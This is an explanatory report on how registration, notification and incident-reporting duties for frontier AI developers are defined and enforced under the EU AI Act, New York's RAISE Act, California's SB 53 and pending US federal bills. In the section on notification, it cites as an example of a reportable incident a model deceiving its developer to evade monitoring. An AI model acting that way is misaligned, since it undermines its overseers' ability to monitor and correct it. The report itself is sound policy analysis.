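# Enforcing Registration and Notification Duties on Frontier AI Developers

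## What registration and notification duties require of AI developers

Registration and notification duties require companies that train the most capable AI models to identify themselves or their models to a public authority. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to notify the European Commission of their largest models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a register that developers must join by 1 January 2027. These duties are new and neither law has much of an enforcement record, so most evidence about enforcing such duties comes from older registration laws in finance, lobbying, data brokerage and merger control.

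### Registering, notifying, reporting and holding a licence

A registration duty requires a company to put its identity and other specified facts on a regulator's register, usually as a condition of operating. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The disclosure statement says who the company is, who owns it and whom to contact. The company files it with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's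 Department of Financial Services.

A notification duty is narrower than a registration duty. It requires a company to tell the regulator about a particular fact or event by a deadline. In the EU, a provider must notify the AI Office when a model meets, or will meet, the test for a "model with systemic risk", the AI Act's class of most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this class. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Each notice covers one model, so a provider with three such models must submit three notices, whereas New York would require one statement.

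Incident reporting is a kind of notification that is required only after something goes wrong. A developer in New York has 72 hours to tell DIGIT of a "critical safety incident", such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

A licence differs from a registration because the authority may refuse it, whereas a registration takes effect once the company has made a complete filing. The clearest AI example in American law is the permission Nvidia and AMD need from the Commerce Department to sell advanced processors to Chinese buyers. Licensing records reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) show approvals for nearly 880,000 chips as of May. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, uses both instruments. Large developers would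 only have to file a disclosure statement, but the outside organisations that assess the very largest of them would need a licence. The Commerce Department could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the industry and had an adequate plan, and would have to revoke it on listed grounds.

### Why the laws count computing operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Twenty thousand such chips, running at 40 per cent of that peak, would need just under five months.

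Lawmakers use training compute mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities until the model exists. More compute has also generally meant more capability. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and ordinary software firms. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the 10^26 threshold in a bill on federal testing of advanced systems is deliberately high for this last reason, so that it covers frontier models and not routine commercial ones.

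Compute is only a proxy for risk, and the American laws usually add a test of the company's size. New York uses revenue alone. The FRONTIER Act would require more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A heavily funded laboratory with modest sales would therefore be exempt from New York's register but covered by the federal one. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would not count operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the prior year. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed sum in dollars buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to reach the training-cost threshold would rise automatically.

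### Administrative, civil and criminal enforcement

A breach can lead to three kinds of proceeding, which differ in who decides the case, how much proof is required and what penalties are possible.

In administrative enforcement, the agency decides and a court reviews the decision afterwards. After giving notice and holding a hearing, DIGIT may penalise a large developer for operating without a current disclosure statement. The penalty is $1,000 for each day of non-compliance, plus unpaid assessments and costs (Davis Polk, 2026). A New York court will generally uphold an agency's findings if substantial evidence in the record supports them, a lower standard than proof that something is more likely than not. The EU's system is also administrative. The Commission imposes the fine, and the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or raise it.

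In civil enforcement, a court decides the case from the start. New York's Attorney General may sue a large frontier developer for violations such as failing to transmit a required document or report an incident, and must prove that the breach more likely than not occurred. The maximum penalty is far higher, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. National Law Review (2026) notes that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the duties begin.

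Criminal enforcement requires a prosecutor, proof beyond reasonable doubt and, almost always, proof of a guilty state of mind, but it can punish individuals, including with prison. It plays a small part in enforcing registration and notification duties. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act reserves criminal liability for wilful breaches of emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that merely failed to register would face a civil penalty for each day it remained unregistered.

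### The duties as they stood in December 2026

California's SB 53 came before New York's law and has been in force since January 2026, but Davis Polk notes that it has no equivalent of the disclosure statement. Illinois followed with SB 315, which The Paypers (2026) describes as similar to California's law but with independent safety audits added.

| Law | Who files | What they file | With whom | From when | Registration? |
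|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Notification of each model; reports of serious incidents | AI Office | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | No, but the Commission must publish a list of the notified and designated models |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers; for incidents, all frontier developers | Disclosure statement; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | DIGIT | 1 January 2027; portal open since 10 November 2026 | Yes |
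| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers; for incidents, all frontier developers | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | California Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | No: reports only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developers | Incident reports, alongside published frameworks and independent audits | State authorities | Start of 2027 | None in the outline by The Paypers |
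| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | Providers of public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | 15 August 2023 | Yes, a filing that works much like a licence |

Unlike the other rules, China's applies based on a service's reach among the public, not training compute. Officials also examine the service before they accept the filing, and in practice a provider waits for them before launching. Under the definitions above, this is closer to a licence than to a registration, regardless of the Chinese term.

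Deadlines for reporting incidents vary just as much. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. Both states cut the time to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to whichever authority can act, such as the police. The EU's statute requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice that most large providers have signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would copy New York's 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, while H.R. 9917 would give companies 15 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security.

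A short reporting deadline matters less if the law covers few incidents. In New York, the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have three days to report the theft under the federal bill, but might not have to report it to DIGIT under New York law.

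### The federal reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

The United States had a national duty of this kind for a while. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure later used by California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of tests in which experts try to elicit dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

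In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing these one-off demands with quarterly reporting. Each quarter, a company would have told the bureau whether it had any training run or cluster above the thresholds, or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed, and the scheme produced no published enforcement case. It showed how easily a reporting duty based on an executive order can be ended, whereas ending New York's or the EU's would take legislation or a court ruling.

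### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals dominated the discussion in the second half of 2026. On their known terms, only the FRONTIER Act would require developers to register. Developers would file a disclosure statement worded much like New York's but renew it every year instead of every two, and a list of the companies that have filed would be published. The duty would begin one year after enactment or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

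Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day and no further action as of September. Other AI bills had also stalled in the House. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the floor by 17 September.

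John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have not published the text of their Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a model's release, subject to challenge in federal court. The talks had stopped by the end of that month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election.

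Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that developers would have to report major safety incidents to Commerce. Neither account mentions a register of developers.

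The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January and led to proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act before any vote on it. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the July summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the state laws concerned. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one and displace only weaker ones. The new version would also widen incident reporting, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A week later, Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for the outline. On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no consensus on the core of a law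 or on whether it should override state laws. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for a law on frontier models but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. New York's register will almost certainly begin its first year without a federal counterpart.

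### The case for a register and the case against

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), a Carnegie Endowment essay by Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, argues that governments cannot oversee a technology without knowing who is building what. It proposes that developers of the largest models disclose basic facts about them to the government in confidence. Later rules could build on this information.

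A register also makes other duties easier to enforce. Under a law like California's, silence from a developer may mean that nothing has gone wrong, that the developer is hiding something, or that the state has never heard of it. A register at least gives the regulator a list of names to compare with outside evidence, and a person at each company who must answer the regulator's questions. The regulator can also check whether a statement is on file much more easily than whether a company followed its own safety framework.

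The register matters more for a laboratory that will reach the threshold next year, or a foreign company whose model runs on servers in New York, than for the leading developers. These companies are also the most likely to miss the requirement. Regulators can identify the leaders without a portal. Stan's article lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models.

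Industry's complaints about cost mostly concern requirements other than registration. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 from overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws as a whole, in a year when legislatures considered 1,134 bills, so it is little help in judging what it costs to file a form with names, owners and contacts. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the industry's objections to the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act concern audits and data sharing. Developers pay for the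 registers through New York's assessments and the federal bill's fees, but companies of this size will hardly notice the cost of the filing itself.

The fear that registration is a step towards licensing deserves more weight. As in China, a filing becomes a permission once officials can decline to accept it. New York's act gives DIGIT no express power to refuse a developer, but it does let the office prescribe the form and demand whatever information it requires. An office that kept calling statements incomplete could prevent a company from completing its registration. But governments can also stop models without a register. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, when no federal register existed. The Senate draft and Anthropic's own bill would also let the government block models directly. A legislature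 can keep a register from becoming a licence by writing into the statute that a complete filing takes effect without anyone's approval.

The hardest objection to answer is that thresholds become outdated. As methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, so dangerous models may fall below a fixed threshold. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models may rise above it. The EU can address both problems because the Commission can amend the threshold and designate models that fall below it. In New York, DIGIT can only recommend changes to the legislature, in yearly reports that begin in 2028. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to set thresholds that match the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but only allows it to raise them. If a dangerous model were trained with 10^25 operations, Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover it without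 a new act of Congress.

Whoever holds these powers also needs staff to check the filings, because an unchecked register would record only the companies that meant to comply anyway. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a single line in the bill's definitions creates the position of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the official who would receive all the filings. That official would also have 180 days to write the main regulations.

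Enforcing a filing duty involves steps in a fixed order. The duty begins when a developer crosses the thresholds, which is the trigger. The developer must then submit a complete filing on time. A company that owes a filing and has not made it is a non-filer, whatever the reason. Detection means finding non-filers, often through a request for information, the regulator's formal demand for documents or answers. The authority must then prove that the company owed the filing and did not make it. It must also prove any state of mind that the law requires for punishment, known as the fault standard. A sanction follows, and the last step is compliance, in which the company files and keeps its entry up to date.

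## Who must file, and when the duty begins

Whether a company must file can depend on its size, its model, its connection with the territory and the date. New York considers all four, while the EU disregards size. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold access to it in both places would therefore have to notify the European Commission but would not have to register in New York.

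### The European test

Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

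Specialised models fall outside the duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this description but can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count. New York's law similarly covers only foundation models, which have broad training data and can be adapted to many tasks.

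The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider at most two weeks to notify, counted from when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger matters more in practice. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* (part of the Act's explanatory preamble), training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before a run ends that it will pass the threshold. Early notice is especially useful if the developer plans to release the model openly, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download it.

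The European Commission draws a stricter conclusion from this in its guidelines. Developers should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the main pre-training run, the long first run that gives the model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period begins. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute for the rest of its life, since later training may push the total over the threshold.

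The guidelines are more lenient than the statute on one point. Read literally, Article 52 requires notice of any model with high-impact capabilities, including one that matches the best models but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission currently recognises only two triggers, which are crossing the compute threshold and substantially modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, but the Commission has committed itself to following them when it enforces the Act, so it would struggle to justify fining a provider that had followed them. It could still designate the model on its own initiative.

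When a provider notifies, it may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its other obligations continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because a risky model with good safeguards still belongs in the class. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, since that standard changes over time under the guidelines. A provider whose model was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 might succeed with this argument, because the model is probably well behind the leaders. The provider would still have to notify, and would breach Article 52 if it failed to do so because it expected to win.

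### New York's tests

Under New York's definitions, a frontier developer is a person that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. It has to register only if its group's revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out.

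The words "intends to use" mean that the duty begins when training starts, with no two-week allowance. The ban on working without a current disclosure statement also covers development, so the statement must be on file when the training run starts.

A developer could contest this reading. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, in the past tense, so a company in the middle of a run could argue that it is not yet developing a frontier model. DIGIT would have a good answer, which is that the words about beginning training and intending to use the compute would have no purpose if a model became a frontier model only after crossing the threshold. No court has ruled on this, and DIGIT could settle most of the doubt by regulation.

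The revenue test can require a company to register on a day when it does nothing new. Suppose a laboratory earns $450 million in 2026, then trains a frontier model and earns $700 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, before its accountants have closed the books for 2027. The act gives it no grace period, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow 90 days.

All of the group's revenue counts, not only its revenue from AI. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. The text published by the New York State Senate does not define control, so it may be unclear whether a start-up has to register. For example, a large technology company might own 30 per cent of a start-up and appoint some of its directors. The investor's revenue would put the start-up far over the limit, but it counts only if this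 arrangement amounts to control.

### Territory and dates

The European duty applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Offering the model through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use it), a download or a chatbot counts as placing it on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, purely internal use also counts if the company needs the model to provide a service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer can avoid the duty by clearly excluding the EU from distribution. If a customer nevertheless builds the model into a product sold there, the customer becomes the provider.

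The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. A company still training a model could therefore argue that it is not yet a provider and that its model is not yet covered. In its guidelines, however, the Commission expects notice from any company that is training, or planning to train, a model it intends to place on the market. The words "will be met" in Article 52 support the Commission's reading, because they would have little effect if the duty began at release. A company that trains a model only for its own research, with no plan to release it, seems to owe no notice.

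New York's act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a Californian laboratory with customers in New York is covered. The act doesn't define "develop" or "operate", so a laboratory with no customers there might still be covered if its engineers in Manhattan work on a training run in Texas. California's law, SB 53, has no such limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 is not expressly confined to developers based in the state, so it may reach developers elsewhere.

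Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, even if they keep developing those models. A large model from 2024 may therefore lawfully be missing from the Commission's list for now. The Commission expected notice within two weeks of 2 August 2025 for training runs already under way or planned on that date. New York makes no exception for older models. A company whose only frontier model dates from 2024 must register by 1 January 2027 if it still operates the model in the state and its group earned more than $500 million in 2026.

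### What counts as training compute

Under the Commission's basic rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. New York's act counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did.

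| Computation | EU guidelines | New York's act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, under the general rule | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Counts, including samples later discarded | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the models whose weights go into a merged model | Counts | Not mentioned |
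| Training the parent model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training separate reward models, which score the model's attempts | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety evaluations and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

The largest difference comes from synthetic data, meaning text or other material that AI models produce for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. A developer therefore needs to keep records of data generation as well as training runs. Under New York's act, a developer could argue that data generation is not part of a "training run".

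The guidelines let providers use any estimation method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. They describe two. One uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak actually achieved. The other uses the design of the model:

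C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more.

The guidelines give this second formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and define P as the total number of parameters. Many recent models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token, so the number of active parameters gives a better estimate for them. If a developer used the total for a sparse model with 4 trillion parameters, of which 500 billion are active, the estimate would be eight times the real compute.

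The 30 per cent margin matters only near the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP counts as below the European threshold even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. New York's act provides no margin, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^25 but actually used 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold. Companies in that position would benefit from following National Law Review's advice to record their compute assumptions, affiliates' revenue and links to New York.

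### An example with dates

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters, trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The run uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twelve times the European threshold and 20 per cent above New York's. The company has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that peak, so together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. The run passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 14.5 days, passes New York's threshold of 10^26 after about 145 days and ends after about 174.

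The company approves the plan on 1 March 2027 and starts training on 1 April. It intends to sell the model in the EU, and some of its engineers work in New York.

- **1 March:** the company knows that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the European two weeks begin.
- **15 March:** the notice to the Commission is due, 17 days before training starts.
- **1 April:** training starts, and the company must have a disclosure statement on file with DIGIT.
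- **15 April:** the run passes 10^25 FLOP.
- **23 August:** the run passes 10^26 FLOP.

If the company waited for the run to pass 10^25 and then took two weeks to notify, it would notify on 29 April, 45 days late. It might argue that plans can change and that it knew nothing for certain until training began. Even on that argument, the notice would be due on 15 April, when the run crossed the threshold, and would be two weeks late. In New York, a company that waited until then would have been developing the model unregistered for almost five months.

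The start date is harder to determine when plans change. Suppose another developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below New York's threshold, and intends to stop there. Three months later, it decides to add 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The duty starts with that decision, because the developer has already begun training and now intends to exceed the threshold. A regulator would have to find out when the developer made the decision.

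### Distilled, modified and merged models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. The European Commission excludes the parent's training compute from the student's total but counts the compute used to generate private training data, which can be enough to cross the threshold by itself. If the parent has 5 × 10^11 active parameters, each token it generates takes about 10^12 FLOP, and 10 trillion tokens take 10^25. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens would add only 1.8 × 10^24. The student's provider would have to notify the Commission mainly because of the compute used to generate the data.

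The guidelines are less clear about a company that distils its own model. They treat all later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from another. The distilled model might therefore count as a version of a model the company has already given notice of, and need no separate notice.

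New York's RAISE Act now excludes most distilled models. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The 2026 amendments removed that clause, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The change affects the register mainly when a company distills another company's frontier model, because a company that distills its own must already register for the original.

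A company that modifies another company's open model may have to file. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A modifier that becomes the provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must notify the Commission itself.

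A fixed fraction leaves a gap for models that start just below the threshold. Suppose an open model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company adds 4 × 10^24, half the original compute, it becomes the provider of a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 and must notify. If it adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is still above the threshold, but the addition is 31 per cent of the original compute, so the company is not the provider under the one-third test. The original developer did not do the extra training, so neither company clearly has a duty to notify. The Commission could argue that the one-third figure is only indicative and that the modification changed the model significantly, or it could designate the model.

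New York's definition of a frontier model counts the combined compute of the original training run and later modifications, but its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use". A company that spends 10^24 operations fine-tuning someone else's 2 × 10^26 model has worked on a frontier model but has not itself used the threshold amount. The better reading is that it need not register. Otherwise, any company that fine-tuned a large enough open model would be a frontier developer, and the wealthier ones would have to register.

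A developer can merge two models with the same architecture in minutes by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. The European rule adds together the training compute of both models, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces one that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. New York's act counts material modifications to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and leaves it unclear whether the second model's training compute belongs in the total.

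### Avoiding the thresholds

A company complies with the law if it keeps a model slightly below a threshold or sells nothing in Europe. It is avoiding the law if it arranges its work so that a model of the kind the law covers appears to fall outside it.

The simplest arrangement is to divide training between affiliates. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. New York's rule on affiliates applies only to revenue, so each subsidiary could claim to have used less than 10^26. But the act's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Under that definition, the two subsidiaries are one person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, though it does not specify which of them must file. The EU guidelines reach a similar result by treating work done on the provider's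 behalf as the provider's own. The one-third test protects only companies that are independent of the original developer.

The exception for public synthetic data looks easier to exploit. A developer could generate a large dataset, publish it and leave the compute used to generate it out of its estimate. The European Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but that reason does not apply to the company that generated it. The general rule that compute counts if it contributes to a model's capabilities suggests that the developer should include it, and the Commission says that its list of exclusions may change. Publishing the data also has a drawback for the developer, since competitors could train on it.

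Neither count includes the computation a model uses while answering. Many current models do better on hard problems by working through long chains of reasoning before they reply. A model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters uses about 10^15 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 10^17 to write 100,000. The longer answer may be far better, but the training total stays the same. The compute used to answer counts only if the developer later uses the reasoning as private training data. This gap can arise without any company trying to avoid the duty, and better record-keeping would not close it. A regulator would need a test based on the model's capability or on the company itself.

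### Should the trigger be the model or the company?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using compute as a first filter because it is available early, it tracks capability, and outsiders can check it to some extent. They consider it too crude to decide which safeguards a model needs, but suitable for deciding which models a regulator should hear about. A notification duty fits that limited role well, because if the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has only filed an unnecessary notice.

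Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, using a trigger such as their spending on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it uses models it has not released, and that no property of a single model tracks this well. A spending test would also resolve most of the hard cases above, because a company that spends billions on AI is covered whether it distils or merges models or relies on long reasoning.

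New York moved partway towards this view. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final act dropped the cost test and, according to Morrison Foerster, defined large developers by revenue instead of compute. Revenue is easier to prove because a regulator can read it in audited accounts, whereas compute figures are in the developer's own logs.

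The company test suits a register better than a notification duty. A register lists companies, and a company's status changes at most once a year, whereas the Commission supervises particular models, so it needs to know which ones exist. But a test of revenue or spending would miss a small company that made something dangerous from a large open model. New York's combination does not solve this, because it covers only developers that meet both tests. A legislature worried about missing someone could require registration from companies that meet either test, though this would also register some large companies with unremarkable models.

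The number of models above each threshold also affects the choice. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass that threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite calls from experts and EU governments. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. These figures are estimates, because developers seldom publish their training compute. If they are roughly right, an unchanged European threshold would bring the Commission more notices each year, many of them about models well behind the frontier. New York's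 register would grow more slowly, because each company files only one statement.

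## What the filing contains, and legal objections to requiring it

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, printed in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a developer's entry in the state register to give the company's names, addresses and owners and three people to contact. The developer doesn't have to report which models it has trained, how much compute it used or what revenue it earned, although those facts determine whether it has to file.

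### What each item is for

The company must give every name under which it does business. Customers usually know a developer by the name of its chatbot, so this lets DIGIT trace a product to the legal entity responsible for it. The company must also give its principal address and the address of each office in New York, so the state knows where to deliver papers. A New York office is also some evidence, though not proof, that the company works on its models in the state.

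The rules on owners are stricter for private companies. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and everyone who held that much in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50 per cent or more, and a company with widely spread shares has none. These names help DIGIT work out whose revenue counts towards the $500 million limit, and whom to pursue if the developer sells its models or dissolves. If a technology company owns 30 per cent of a private start-up, the start-up must name it in the statement, and DIGIT can then ask whether the company controls the start-up. But a start-up that believes it is below the limit will not file, so DIGIT would have to learn of the investor some other way.

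The drafting leaves unclear which rule applies to a laboratory wholly owned by a listed company, which is a common case. The 5 per cent rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, and the 50 per cent rule applies if the ultimate parent is publicly traded. Such a laboratory meets both conditions, because it is privately held and its parent is publicly traded. DIGIT can settle this in its form.

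The first of the three contacts receives inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. Those bodies will likely include the Attorney General's new AI unit, which was still hiring in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company that has named three people will find it hard to claim that a letter never reached anyone responsible. But the statute does not make the contact an agent for accepting lawsuits. To sue, the Attorney General must still serve the company under New York's ordinary rules. Service is easy if the company has an office in the state and slower if it is abroad.

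The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes hands or the reported facts change materially. If a private laboratory sells 6 per cent of its shares to a new investor, it probably has to file again. The section sets no deadline for refiling, but it bars the company from operating without a "current" statement, so an outdated statement may be treated as no statement. DIGIT will find it harder to notice the sale of a model, because the statement does not list the company's models.

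The statement also creates a record of what the company told the state. The Attorney General's larger penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and a company that has registered as one will struggle to deny that status later.

Registered companies pay the regulator's costs in "pro rata shares". The section does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on revenue or some other measure. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the state's budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million. Split equally, that would be $1.3 million each for eight companies, or about $1.16 million each for nine. Registered companies therefore have a modest reason to tell DIGIT about a competitor that has not registered.

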